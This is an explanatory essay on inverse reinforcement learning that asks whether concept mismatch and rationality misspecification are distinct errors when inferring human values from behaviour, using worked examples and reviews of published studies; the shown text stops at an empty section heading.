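# Concept Mismatch and Rationality Misspecification in Inferring Human Values: One Error or Two

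## How values are inferred from behaviour, and two ways the inference can fail

Concept mismatch and rationality misspecification are two errors a machine can make when it infers a person's values from their behaviour. Concept mismatch is an error about how the person pictures the situation, while rationality misspecification is an error about how that picture and the person's wants lead to an action. Either error can lead the machine to attribute values to people that they do not hold.

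Both belong to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical score over situations and actions, and trains a program to collect as much reward as possible. IRL starts with behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. Economists have an older, parallel field called dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust (2026) survey alongside IRL in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. IRL is appealing partly because it is hard to write down a score for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but most people can show how to do it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

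More ambitiously, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed IRL as a way for very powerful AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, call the approach promising but point out that nobody observes values directly, so a learner can predict actions well and still have the values wrong. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will still predict their actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

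### A commuter at a bus stop

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which describes a choice that unfolds in steps. Take a commuter who wants to get home. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Here, she is at the stop and no bus has come. She has two *actions*, waiting or walking. The *dynamics* give the probability of each outcome for each action. Suppose waiting ten minutes brings a bus and gets her home with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves her at the stop, while walking always gets her home in thirty minutes. Her *reward function* gives 10 points for arriving home and nothing for anything else.

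The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step from now counts relative to the same reward now. If a step is ten minutes and γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 for arriving home three steps from now is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. Her *policy*, the formal description of her behaviour, gives the probability that she takes each action in each state.

From these parts one can compute Q, the expected long-run value of an action:

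Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, V(s′) is the value of acting optimally from s′ onward, and the sum is over all possible next states. For the commuter, Q is 7.29 for walking and 8.78 for waiting. Waiting has the higher value because she will probably be home in ten minutes and can choose again if she isn't.

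A perfect planner would always wait. People are less regular than that, so most IRL methods assume that the probability of an action rises with its Q:

P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a))

This rule is called Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the commuter is equally likely to wait or not. At β = 1 she waits about 82 per cent of the time, and at β = 3 about 99 per cent. Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person picks the best action every time, but the choices look random because the observer cannot see some of the person's passing considerations. On that reading, a low β measures the observer's ignorance and does not imply that the person is careless.

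### Working backwards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), turned the problem into one of probability. Their reason was that behaviour seldom points to a single answer. They give an example with four states in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy. So the learner keeps a probability for each candidate reward function R and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

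P(R | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R), the prior, is how plausible the reward function R was before the learner observed any behaviour. P(behaviour | R), the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if R were what the person valued. The learner calculates the likelihood by computing Q under R, turning Q into action probabilities with the exponential rule, and multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions. The multiplication relies on the person's policy staying the same throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption to study people who are still learning, while *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same likelihood.

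Suppose the learner observes the commuter walking home three days in a row. It starts with two equally plausible reward functions. In the first, she only wants to be home. In the second, she also gets 3 points for setting off on foot, because she likes the walk. With β = 1, she would walk 18 per cent of the time under the first and 78 per cent under the second. After three walks, the learner assigns 99 per cent probability to the second.

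Now suppose she is going by last year's timetable, and thinks the probability of a bus coming within ten minutes is 0.2 rather than 0.8. Given that belief, walking is slightly better even for someone who gets no pleasure from it. A learner that computed Q using her beliefs would be only about 70 per cent sure that she likes the walk.

Or suppose she knows the current timetable but chooses haphazardly, with a β of 0.2. Her three walks are then weak evidence, so a learner using the right β would again be about 70 per cent sure.

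### The two assumptions inside the likelihood

The commuter's case shows that, besides a reward function, the likelihood requires a model of the situation for computing Q and a rule that turns Q into action.

A person's *construal* is the simplified or mistaken version of the situation on which they plan. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) models it explicitly, writing the construed dynamics as T̃ and the real dynamics as T. The learner infers R and T̃ together from a likelihood P(behaviour | R, T̃). Most of the literature leaves the construal out. Ramachandran and Amir take the dynamics as given and compute Q on them, which amounts to assuming that the person knows how the world works. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does the same in its main text. It allows other models of how the expert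 chooses, which give other likelihoods, but keeps the transition probabilities fixed. Economists call the corresponding assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one.

The learner's *rationality model* is its assumption about everything else that connects values to action. It usually consists of the exponential rule and its β. The discount factor also belongs in the rationality model, though this is less obvious because it is used to calculate Q. It describes how a person weighs later outcomes against sooner ones, and two people can agree on every fact about a situation and still discount differently.

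*Concept mismatch* is a difference between the representation the learner assumes and the one the person acted on, whichever is more accurate. *Rationality misspecification* is an error in the rationality model. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) use the term *behavioural model* for the whole assumed mapping from reward function to behaviour, which includes both the representation and the rationality model.

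The word "concept" is arguably used too broadly here, because it also covers what ordinary speech would call beliefs. A commuter with an old timetable has the same concept of a bus as everyone else but is wrong about when it comes. The formal model doesn't distinguish a missing concept from a wrong belief, because it represents both as a T̃ that differs from T. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) also use the word broadly, for whatever people and machines use to understand the world, and argue that the two must share concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values.

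Steinhardt and Evans illustrate rationality misspecification with a case of procrastination. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it to the last day. Two learners try to infer how much finishing is worth to this person. One assumes a planner who is optimal apart from random noise. Such a planner would start on the first day or never, so after six days of delay the learner is very confident that the person does not care about the paper. When the person finally does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. The other learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give the present so much weight that they keep postponing what they meant to do. It never becomes confident that the person does not care. The person need not be wrong about the deadline, the work or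 the reward.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, make a similar distinction for software. They split an agent's behaviour into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a decision mechanism that turns the two into an action. They note that failures in each can look alike from outside but call for different interventions. They studied a language model moving through a small grid drawn in text. In three cases chosen as illustrations, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These cases don't establish how often this happens, but they show that an action can go wrong when the relevant information is available. A learner that observed only the action could easily mistake such a failure for a false belief.

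### Three forms of concept mismatch

The definition of concept mismatch covers cases that differ in who has made a mistake about what.

**The person has a false belief.** In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone sets out for a café, not knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge will infer some other preference, such as a liking for walks, instead of the wish for a drink. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) observe in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that earlier models attribute poor choices to random noise or a known bias. They treat false beliefs as a separate source of error, since a person may choose almost perfectly according to an internal model that is wrong. For example, people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, so drivers skid on icy roads. Standard IRL computes Q on the real dynamics, which assumes that the person knows them, and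 so it learns the wrong rewards.

**The person leaves out detail.** Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one that holds more. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a preference for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The shopper has no false beliefs about either packet, but never considered the cheap one. Leaving out detail can be reasonable. Rane and colleagues build on research by the psychologist Mark Ho and others, in which people prefer simpler construals because they take less effort, and often plan well enough with them. It can also be dangerous, as when a pedestrian stands in a bike lane without noticing it. A learner that assumes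 the pedestrian took the lane into account might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. Whether or not the simplification was sensible, the learner's mistake is to assume that the person planned with every detail in view.

**The learner lacks a distinction that the person uses.** In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. None of the robot's possible objectives includes distance from people. It still has to explain the push, so it adjusts something that it does represent. Its objective then changes in a way she never intended, even though her own understanding of the situation is sound.

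This last form concerns a different part of the formalism, the features that define the reward. Many robots score a situation with a weighted sum of measurable features, and learn the reward by learning the weights. If the list of features omits something the person cares about, no choice of weights is correct, and a better account of her beliefs about the dynamics will not help. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes lists that lack a relevant feature, include an irrelevant one, or define a feature at the wrong level of abstraction. For example, a robot that carries coffee past a desk may have no feature for avoiding laptops. Once someone has told it about the laptop, it may still ignore the phone beside it, although the owner was concerned about electronics in general.

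### Alice, the bakery and the fast-food shop

The rest of the comparison uses one example, adapted slightly from Rane and colleagues, who tested a maze version on learning programs and on people.

Alice wants a coffee. She strongly prefers a family bakery, which has good coffee and her favourite pastry, to a fast-food shop, where she has to queue and overpay for a decent cup. If she thinks she can reach both, she intends to go to the bakery, however far it is. A learner watches her make three trips through different parts of the city. On one trip, she can reach both places from the street. On the other two, the bakery is in an enclosed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building that Alice believes is locked. She goes to the bakery once and to the fast-food shop twice.

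The learner has an accurate map, including which doors are open, and sees where Alice goes but not what she believes about the doors. If it assumes that she knows what the map shows, two visits out of three suggest a preference for fast food. If it allows that she may think the building is locked, those two visits reveal little about her tastes, and the trip on which she had a real choice is the strongest evidence. It could also suppose that she knows about the door, prefers the bakery and chooses unreliably.

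In the example as told, Alice has a false belief. If she instead walked past the building without ever considering whether its door opens, the example would be a case of omitted detail, but her route would be the same.

Construal and rationality can be just as hard to tell apart. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, whom a learner might take to want to reset passwords. Forgetting is a limit of the mind, which suggests the rationality model, but it affects behaviour by leaving the person with wrong or missing information. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models seemingly irrational behaviour this way, as the result of imperfect memory and the biased beliefs it produces. Inattention has been modelled both ways. Freedman and colleagues change what the shopper is assumed to have seen, treating an option she overlooked as missing from the set she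 chose from. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead changes how reliably people are assumed to choose when they show a robot what to do. It gives each feature of the task its own rationality parameter, which is low for features that received little attention.

Such cases raise the question of whether concept mismatch and rationality misspecification are two errors or one error described in two ways. One answer is that they are two, because a person can choose well based on a wrong picture of the situation, or choose badly despite picturing it correctly. Another is that they are one, because the learner uses only a mapping from reward functions to behaviour, and dividing that mapping into construal and rationality is only a convention. A third is that one produces the other, because people with limited time, memory and attention settle for simplified pictures, so a learner's error about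 how they think becomes an error about how they picture the situation.

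## The view that they are separate errors

The first argument for two separate errors is that a false belief and a careless way of choosing would affect different trips. Alice's belief about the building affects only the trips on which the building matters, while carelessness, or a habit of discounting later rewards too heavily, would affect every trip, including those through open streets. If someone told her that the door was open, she would probably go somewhere else on two trips out of three, with no change in her tastes or in how carefully she chooses.

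*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) gives some evidence that beliefs can change in this way. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In a human study, participants' beliefs about what the system could do significantly affected the preferences they gave, and simple interventions changed those beliefs.

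Formal models often treat the two errors as separate. Rawat and Rust describe a tradition in cognitive science, Bayesian Theory of Mind, that treats people as planners acting on beliefs that may be false. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) separately models the features in which a human evaluator thinks, her beliefs about which features a piece of behaviour had, and the value she puts on each feature. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives simulated people one fault at a time. Some underestimate how often their moves will go astray, while others understand the situation but discount the future too heavily. It is easy to keep the faults apart in a simulation because the programmer decides which one to put in. It is harder to determine what happens to a learner that allows for the wrong one.

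### Alice's three trips as a calculation

Suppose the bakery is worth either 2 points more or 2 points less to Alice than the fast-food shop, and the learner initially assigns equal probability to each possibility. Distance does not matter to her, so each trip is a single choice. With β = 1, the exponential rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.881, that she goes to the place she prefers when she thinks she can reach both, and 0.119 that she goes to the other.

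One learner assumes that she knows every route, so it treats all three trips as free choices. If she prefers the bakery, the probability of one visit there and two to the fast-food shop is 0.881 × 0.119 × 0.119, or about 0.0125. If she prefers fast food, it is 0.119 × 0.881 × 0.881, or about 0.092. The learner therefore gives the bakery preference a probability of only 0.12.

A second learner initially gives a probability of 0.5 to her not knowing that the building is open. If she does not know, she is certain to choose fast food on the two courtyard trips, so only the other trip is evidence of her tastes. Averaged over both possibilities, the observed trips have a probability of 0.447 if she prefers the bakery and 0.106 if she prefers fast food. The learner therefore gives the bakery preference a probability of 0.81, and becomes about 90 per cent sure that she does not know the building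 is open.

Even if the second learner started with only a one-in-ten chance that she does not know, it would still give the bakery preference a probability of 0.51.

The first learner might try to do better by assuming that Alice chooses less reliably. Each visit to the bakery multiplies the odds that she prefers it by e^(2β), and each visit to the fast-food shop divides them by the same amount. After one of the former and two of the latter, the probability that she prefers the bakery is

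1/(1 + e^(2β))

This expression equals 0.5 when β is 0 and falls as β rises.

| β | Learner that assumes she knows every route | Learner that allows an even chance that she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Allowing for noise can therefore at best remove the first learner's false confidence and return it to its starting beliefs. It can never make the learner favour the right answer. More observations of the same kind move the first learner further from that answer. After nine trips in the same proportions, with β = 1, the first learner puts the probability of the bakery preference at 0.0025 and the second puts it at 0.996.

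The result depends on using the same β for every trip. A learner that could set β to 0 on the courtyard trips alone would ignore them and reach 0.88. But this would require a reason to model Alice as careless exactly when a building stands between her and the bakery, and the obvious reason is that she has the wrong idea about the building.

Allowing for ignorance makes the second learner at most slightly less confident when ignorance is not the explanation. If Alice had gone to the fast-food shop all three times, the first learner would assign a probability of 99.7 per cent to her preferring it, and the second 93 per cent. If she had gone to the bakery all three times, both would assign 99.7 per cent to her preferring it, since two of those visits would be impossible for someone who thought the building was locked.

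Errors about rationality can reverse the learner's answer, just as errors about construal can. In this example, an error in β affects only the learner's confidence, but β is only one part of the rationality model. The learner that ignored hyperbolic discounting became nearly certain that a procrastinator did not care about a paper, even though no false belief was involved.

### Inferring the construal along with the reward

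Rane and colleagues tested the same idea with mazes. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of squares. Most squares in a block are dark blue and impassable, but some are light blue "notches" that a person can walk through. A person who overlooks the difference in colour treats the whole block as an obstacle.

They used three mazes and four simulated people, which gave twelve routes. Each person either understood notches or did not, and preferred either the pink goal or the yellow one. In the hard case, the person prefers pink but does not understand notches. She can reach the pink goal without a notch in only one maze, so she goes there once and to the yellow goal twice, just as Alice goes once to the bakery.

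One learner inferred only the reward and assumed that the person planned on the true maze. The other inferred the reward and the construal together. When the person understood notches, the two performed about equally well. In the hard case, the reward-only learner inferred with high confidence that the person preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink.

Rane and colleagues then showed replays of the routes to 100 human participants. The participants judged, true or false, whether each simulated person realised that they could walk through notches and whether they preferred pink to yellow. In the hard case, 70 per cent got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in each of the other three. Across the four cases, the participants' judgements about preference correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint learner and at 0.757 with those of the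 reward-only learner.

The most informative comparison is between the two simulated people who did not understand notches. Both went to the yellow goal in the two mazes where pink seemed out of reach. They behaved differently only in the third maze, yet 70 per cent of participants said that the first person preferred pink and only 2 per cent said so of the second. Rane and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant. Participants evidently gave great weight to the one maze where the person had a real choice, as the joint learner does, and as the second learner does in Alice's case.

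The correlations are much weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only four data points, one per case. With four points, the usual significance test gives a p-value equal to one minus the size of the correlation, which is why the reported p-values are 0.029 and 0.242. The two learners infer opposite preferences in only one of the four cases, so the gap between the correlations comes mainly from that case.

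The instructions are a more serious limitation. Participants read that each person "will always pick their prefered color goal if they think it's accessible", and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who is not paying attention to notches. The instructions thus stipulated the rationality model and supplied the alternative construal, which left only one possible explanation in the hard case. Someone who always picks their preferred goal, and knows that both are accessible, would not go to pink once and yellow twice. The person must therefore have overlooked the notches, and the visit to pink reveals the preference. The experiment shows that most people can reason in this way when they know the rules, though 30 per cent still got the preference wrong. It did not test how people decide between a false belief and a careless choice when the instructions do not rule out carelessness.

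The joint learner's task was also easy, because its model specified in advance that notches were the feature a person might overlook. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded model like theirs would be insufficient.

### Whether a better rationality model could do the same work

The reward-only learner was a rather weak baseline. It could not explain behavior by false beliefs, but it also had only the standard model of how people choose. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) gave a similar learner more freedom in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*.

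They simulated a driver on a small grid. The driver earned 100 points for reaching the destination, and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving on ice carried no direct penalty, but with probability 0.4 the car slipped to one side. The driver planned using a simplified picture of the road. The simplification followed value-guided construal, a theory of how people choose which details to keep in mind, with an added tendency to overlook ice.

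The researchers recorded 100 drives and fitted a standard IRL learner that assumed the driver saw everything. They gave it the true rewards for cones, cars and the destination, and let it adjust β, a separate rate of completely random actions, the discount factor, and an extra reward for driving on ice. Even the best fit was noisier than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The real driver crossed two icy patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted version crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

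This is better evidence for separate errors than the maze study, because the learner could change several parts of the rationality model and some of the reward, and still could not reproduce the effect of a missing detail. But Banerjee and colleagues chose the scenario to show that such failures can happen, so it doesn't show how common they are. Their extra reward was also simple. A learner that could attach a different reward to each patch of ice might well have fitted the drives better, though it would then have attributed even stranger tastes to the driver.

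### How much a wrong construal can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that ignoring construals is dangerous. They take it from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who studied learners that watch an expert in one environment and have to act in another. A self-driving car might learn from demonstrations on a car that handles differently, for example. Their theorem limits how much worse the learner does as a result:

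|V₁ − V₂| ≤ γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

V₁ is the value of the policy the learner would acquire from an expert in its own environment, and V₂ is the value of the policy it acquires from an expert in the other environment. R_max is the largest absolute reward. The mismatch d measures how much the two environments' dynamics differ. Each state and action has a sum of the absolute differences between the two environments' probabilities for each next state, and d is the largest of these sums. It lies between 0 and 2.

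Rane and colleagues replace the expert's environment with the person's construal. They call the bound tight and infer that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch, the size of the rewards and the discount factor.

The bound is too loose to be informative in a case like Alice's door. Walking through the building always works in reality but never in her construal, so d is 2. With γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 0.9 × 1 × 2 / 0.01, or 180. But if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the discounted total lies between −10 and 10, so the values of two policies can differ by at most 20, a ninth of the bound.

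With these values, the bound drops below 20 only if d is less than about 0.22, meaning that the construal never shifts more than 11 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Taking an open door for a locked one, the kind of mistake that matters for Alice, is far outside that range. Because d is the largest mismatch anywhere, the same mistake about a door in a district she never visits would also give a bound of 180.

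Viano and colleagues also call their bound tight, and refer to an example with a starting state, a good state worth 1 point per step and a bad state worth −1. The loss in that example is γ × d / (1 − γ), which comes to 18 when γ = 0.9 and the mismatch is complete. That is a tenth of what the bound allows. The example is useful to Rane and colleagues mainly because it shows that a mismatch in dynamics can cause a loss of 18 points out of a possible 20. It doesn't show that losses ever reach the bound.

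The theorem also may not apply to false beliefs. In Viano and colleagues' setting, the expert acts in a different environment, and the learner tries to match how often the expert visits each state there. Someone with a false belief plans using one set of dynamics but acts under another. This difference doesn't affect Alice's route around the building, but a driver who forgets about ice and skids on it visits states she did not plan to visit. The theorem would need a further argument to cover her. Even if it does apply, it gives only an upper bound on the damage, so evidence that damage occurs has to come from examples and experiments.

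### Measuring false beliefs separately

Before the work on construals, Reddy and colleagues had found a way to estimate a person's false beliefs without inferring their values at the same time. They first observe the person on tasks where the reward is known. If the person chooses nearly as well as their beliefs allow, any systematic errors in their actions must come from those beliefs. The algorithm searches for the believed dynamics that make the observed actions most probable. It then keeps those dynamics fixed and uses them to infer what the person wants on new tasks.

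A single known task is not enough to identify what someone believes their actions do. If they always head for the same target, a belief that every action leads there would explain anything they do. Tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions in every task.

In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares but was confused about the buttons, so the one she took for "left" might move her down. Standard IRL, which assumed that she knew what the buttons did, could not learn her rewards. When it used her estimated beliefs instead of the true dynamics, it learned her rewards accurately. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together from the same demonstrations did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues say that a user's beliefs are usually too difficult to infer correctly when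 the rewards are unknown. Joint inference worked for Rane and colleagues in a far smaller problem, where the person either understood notches or did not.

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. Players crashed often. The physics that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real game, as if they underestimated how quickly the craft would fall. When a player pressed a button, the researchers' software used this estimate to work out where the player probably expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (F(1,11) = 109.58 and 126.33, both p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75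 to 5.25.

These are large effects, but they do not establish that the players had a false belief. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs but reacts too slowly would also play as though it ran more slowly. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help a player with slow reactions as much as one with a wrong idea of gravity. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but lack the mental resources to plan with them. The rules of the game had also already fixed what the players wanted, so the human study did not test inferring it, which is the step that matters most for learning values.

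In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) tried to infer people's preferences and false beliefs at the same time. Their participants rated a robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. A rating can mislead a learner if the person is wrong about what the robot can do. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may give it a low score for skipping the living room, not knowing that it gets stuck on hardwood floors.

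Their method assumes that people rate a robot by comparing its actions with what they would expect from a robot that served their preferences well, given what they think it can do. It searches for the combination of preferences and beliefs that best explains the ratings. Gong and Zhang first tried it on simulated people who were wrong about a robot's controls on a 49-square grid. They also ran a restricted version that assumed people's beliefs about the robot were correct. When the simulated person had "up" and "down" reversed, the distance between the inferred and true rewards was 12.2 for the full method and 26.7 for the restricted one, which converged in the opposite direction from the true rewards. When the person had all four directions confused, the distances were 12.6 and 24.0.

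They then asked people about a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can use an umbrella to stay dry, but it may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a mobile robot that did not look human. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but people expected the opposite, rating the risk at 3.58 out of 5 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the other robot. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). Participants then rated seven demonstrations. From those ratings, the full method correctly inferred that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. The method that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the other robot dry.

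This is the closest these studies come to a real case in which ignoring a false belief reversed an inferred preference, but the sample was small. Each group had 20 recruits, of whom 12 remained after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. The reversal also concerns which of two groups cared more about its robot. It does not mean that the method mistook any individual's wish to keep a robot dry for a wish to get it wet.

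### What the separation takes for granted

More recently, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) makes the case in general terms. It considers a person who watches pairs of short clips and says which behaviour she prefers. Suppose she wants a robot to reach treasure on its right as quickly as possible, but wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, close to the treasure. She therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that assumes she knows the layout will infer that she attaches some reward to the left edge.

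Marklund and Van Roy score each clip by the rewards it contains plus V, the person's estimate of how much reward will follow after the clip ends. The learner fits the rewards and V separately. In the example, V is high at the left edge because she thinks the treasure is near, while the reward still comes only from reaching the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, whenever the fitted rewards and V reproduce all of her choices between clips, the rewards rank long-run futures as she does. Her false beliefs affect V but not the rewards, so the learner does not need to know what those beliefs are.

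The theorem's conditions include an assumption about how she chooses, namely that her preferences between clips match her preferences between the futures she imagines following from them. If she ignored what happens after a clip, the rewards would still be correct, but the theorem does not guarantee this for every way of choosing badly.

The other studies rely on similar assumptions. Reddy and colleagues assume that people choose almost optimally given their beliefs, and Gong and Zhang assume a fixed rule that turns preferences and beliefs into ratings. Rane and colleagues use the standard exponential rule for their learners and tell their human participants that people always choose what they prefer. Because the decision rule is fixed in advance, these methods can separate a person's beliefs from their values. This is good evidence that false beliefs are a distinct source of error in inferring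 values, but none of the studies required separating a false belief from a faulty decision rule when both were in doubt.

Gong and Zhang reply to a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's preferences and the process by which they act on them. They describe behaviour as the output of a process C applied to a reward function R and a set of beliefs M. If C is known, each observation rules out some combinations of R and M, but if C is unknown, any combination can be made to fit by adjusting C. They argue that the theorem therefore applies only when the process is in question. In their view, learning beliefs is a different and easier problem because beliefs are an input to the process, although they concede that more than one combination of rewards and beliefs may still fit.

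Reddy and colleagues cite the same theorem to explain why learning rewards and beliefs together went badly in their own experiment. For that purpose they define rationality differently, counting a person's internal model of the dynamics as part of it.

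## The view that both are one wrong model of behaviour

If Reddy and colleagues can count a person's picture of the world as part of their rationality when an argument calls for it, the boundary between the two may be only a matter of labelling. A learner uses a construal and a decision rule together, through the likelihood, and for that it needs only the probability of each action under each candidate reward function.

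### One function from values to behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a theory on this observation. They write g for the function that turns a person's reward function into a policy, and f for the function that the learner assumes. If the person's true reward function is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward function R_h that would have produced the same policy under its own assumption:

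f(R_h) = g(R*)

Any difference between f and g is misspecification, whatever its psychological source. The learner is given the entire policy, as if it had unlimited data, so its mistakes cannot come from too few observations.

Alice's g finds routes on a map that wrongly marks an open building as locked, while the learner's f uses the correct map. Another woman might know that the building is open but have a habit of staying out of it. If the two women would act alike whatever they wanted, they have the same g, and the learner makes the same mistake about both. Taking the same three trips doesn't guarantee that they have the same g, because g also covers what each would do if her tastes were different.

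Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if the learner infers a reward function close enough to the true one, whatever the true one is. The learner must also come close enough when its model is correct, and the person must never behave in a way that the model rules out. They use two standards of "close enough". The weaker requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

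By the weaker standard, the exponential rule is robust to any person who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest, which allows for many kinds of carelessness. Alice does not meet this condition, because on the courtyard trips the best action for someone with her tastes is to walk through the building. A procrastinator who will most probably put off a task worth starting does not meet it either. We can tell that both fail the condition without knowing the cause of their behaviour.

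By the stronger standard, the exponential rule tolerates only errors in β. Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error by either standard.

### A wrong map and a wrong discount factor

A wrong transition function is a concept mismatch, and a wrong discount factor is a rationality misspecification. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, almost any sensible behavioural model is no longer guaranteed to recover even the optimal policies. In 2023 they presumed that a small error in either would lead to only a small error in the answer, but left the question for later work.

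Skalse and Abate returned to misspecification in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart, so they are more or less unrelated. If the learner's discount factor or transition function is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 from the true one.

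A small example shows why the size of the error doesn't matter. Suppose someone leaving work can go straight home or go to the gym first. Any reward function for her can be turned into a second one by adding 80 points for reaching the gym and subtracting 100 from the trip home from there. If her discount factor is 0.8, the later loss counts as 80, so the two changes cancel and she behaves the same way under both reward functions. The learner must therefore give the same answer for both. But if it assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it counts the later loss as 90, which makes the gym 10 points less attractive under the second. If it assumed 0.81, the difference would be only 1 point, but making the changes a hundred times larger would raise it to 100. Judging the answer by her own discount factor doesn't help, because the learner then has to choose among reward functions that it cannot tell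 apart but that differ under her discount factor.

The argument about dynamics is similar. Suppose a person on a grid whose edges wrap around thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take her right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives her 1 point for any move towards the right and -1 for any move towards the left. Another gives -1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. She expects trying to go right to earn an average of 1 point under both, so she behaves the same way. If the learner assumes that the floor isn't slippery, it expects every step to go straight, and the second reward function then favours going left.

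These results are good evidence that the distinction between construal and rationality does not predict which errors are safe. The discount factor and β both belong to the rationality model, but of the two, only an error in the discount factor destroys the guarantee, as an error in the map does.

Skalse and Abate also prove a result that isn't about any particular parameter. No continuous behavioural model, including the exponential rule, can guarantee a good answer if the observed policy differs even slightly from the one the model predicts. A reward function multiplied by 0.001 and the same one multiplied by −0.001 rank policies in opposite orders, but both make a person choose almost at random, so a tiny change in behaviour can switch the inferred reward function from one to the other. Excluding very small reward functions does not solve the problem.

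All of this concerns guarantees, which a single bad pair of reward functions can break. It doesn't show that a learner will usually go wrong. Few people enjoy slipping diagonally but dislike walking straight, and a learner that considered only plausible reward functions might avoid the error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but point out that the restricted set would still have to contain the person's true reward function.

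A shared vulnerability also does not make the two errors identical. A wrong discount factor exposes the learner to confusion about when reward arrives, as in the gym example, while a wrong map exposes it to confusion about which outcome of an action is rewarded, as in the slippery floor example. Even in a theory that treats all misspecification alike, the proofs for the two errors rely on different ambiguities.

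### Two errors measured in one unit

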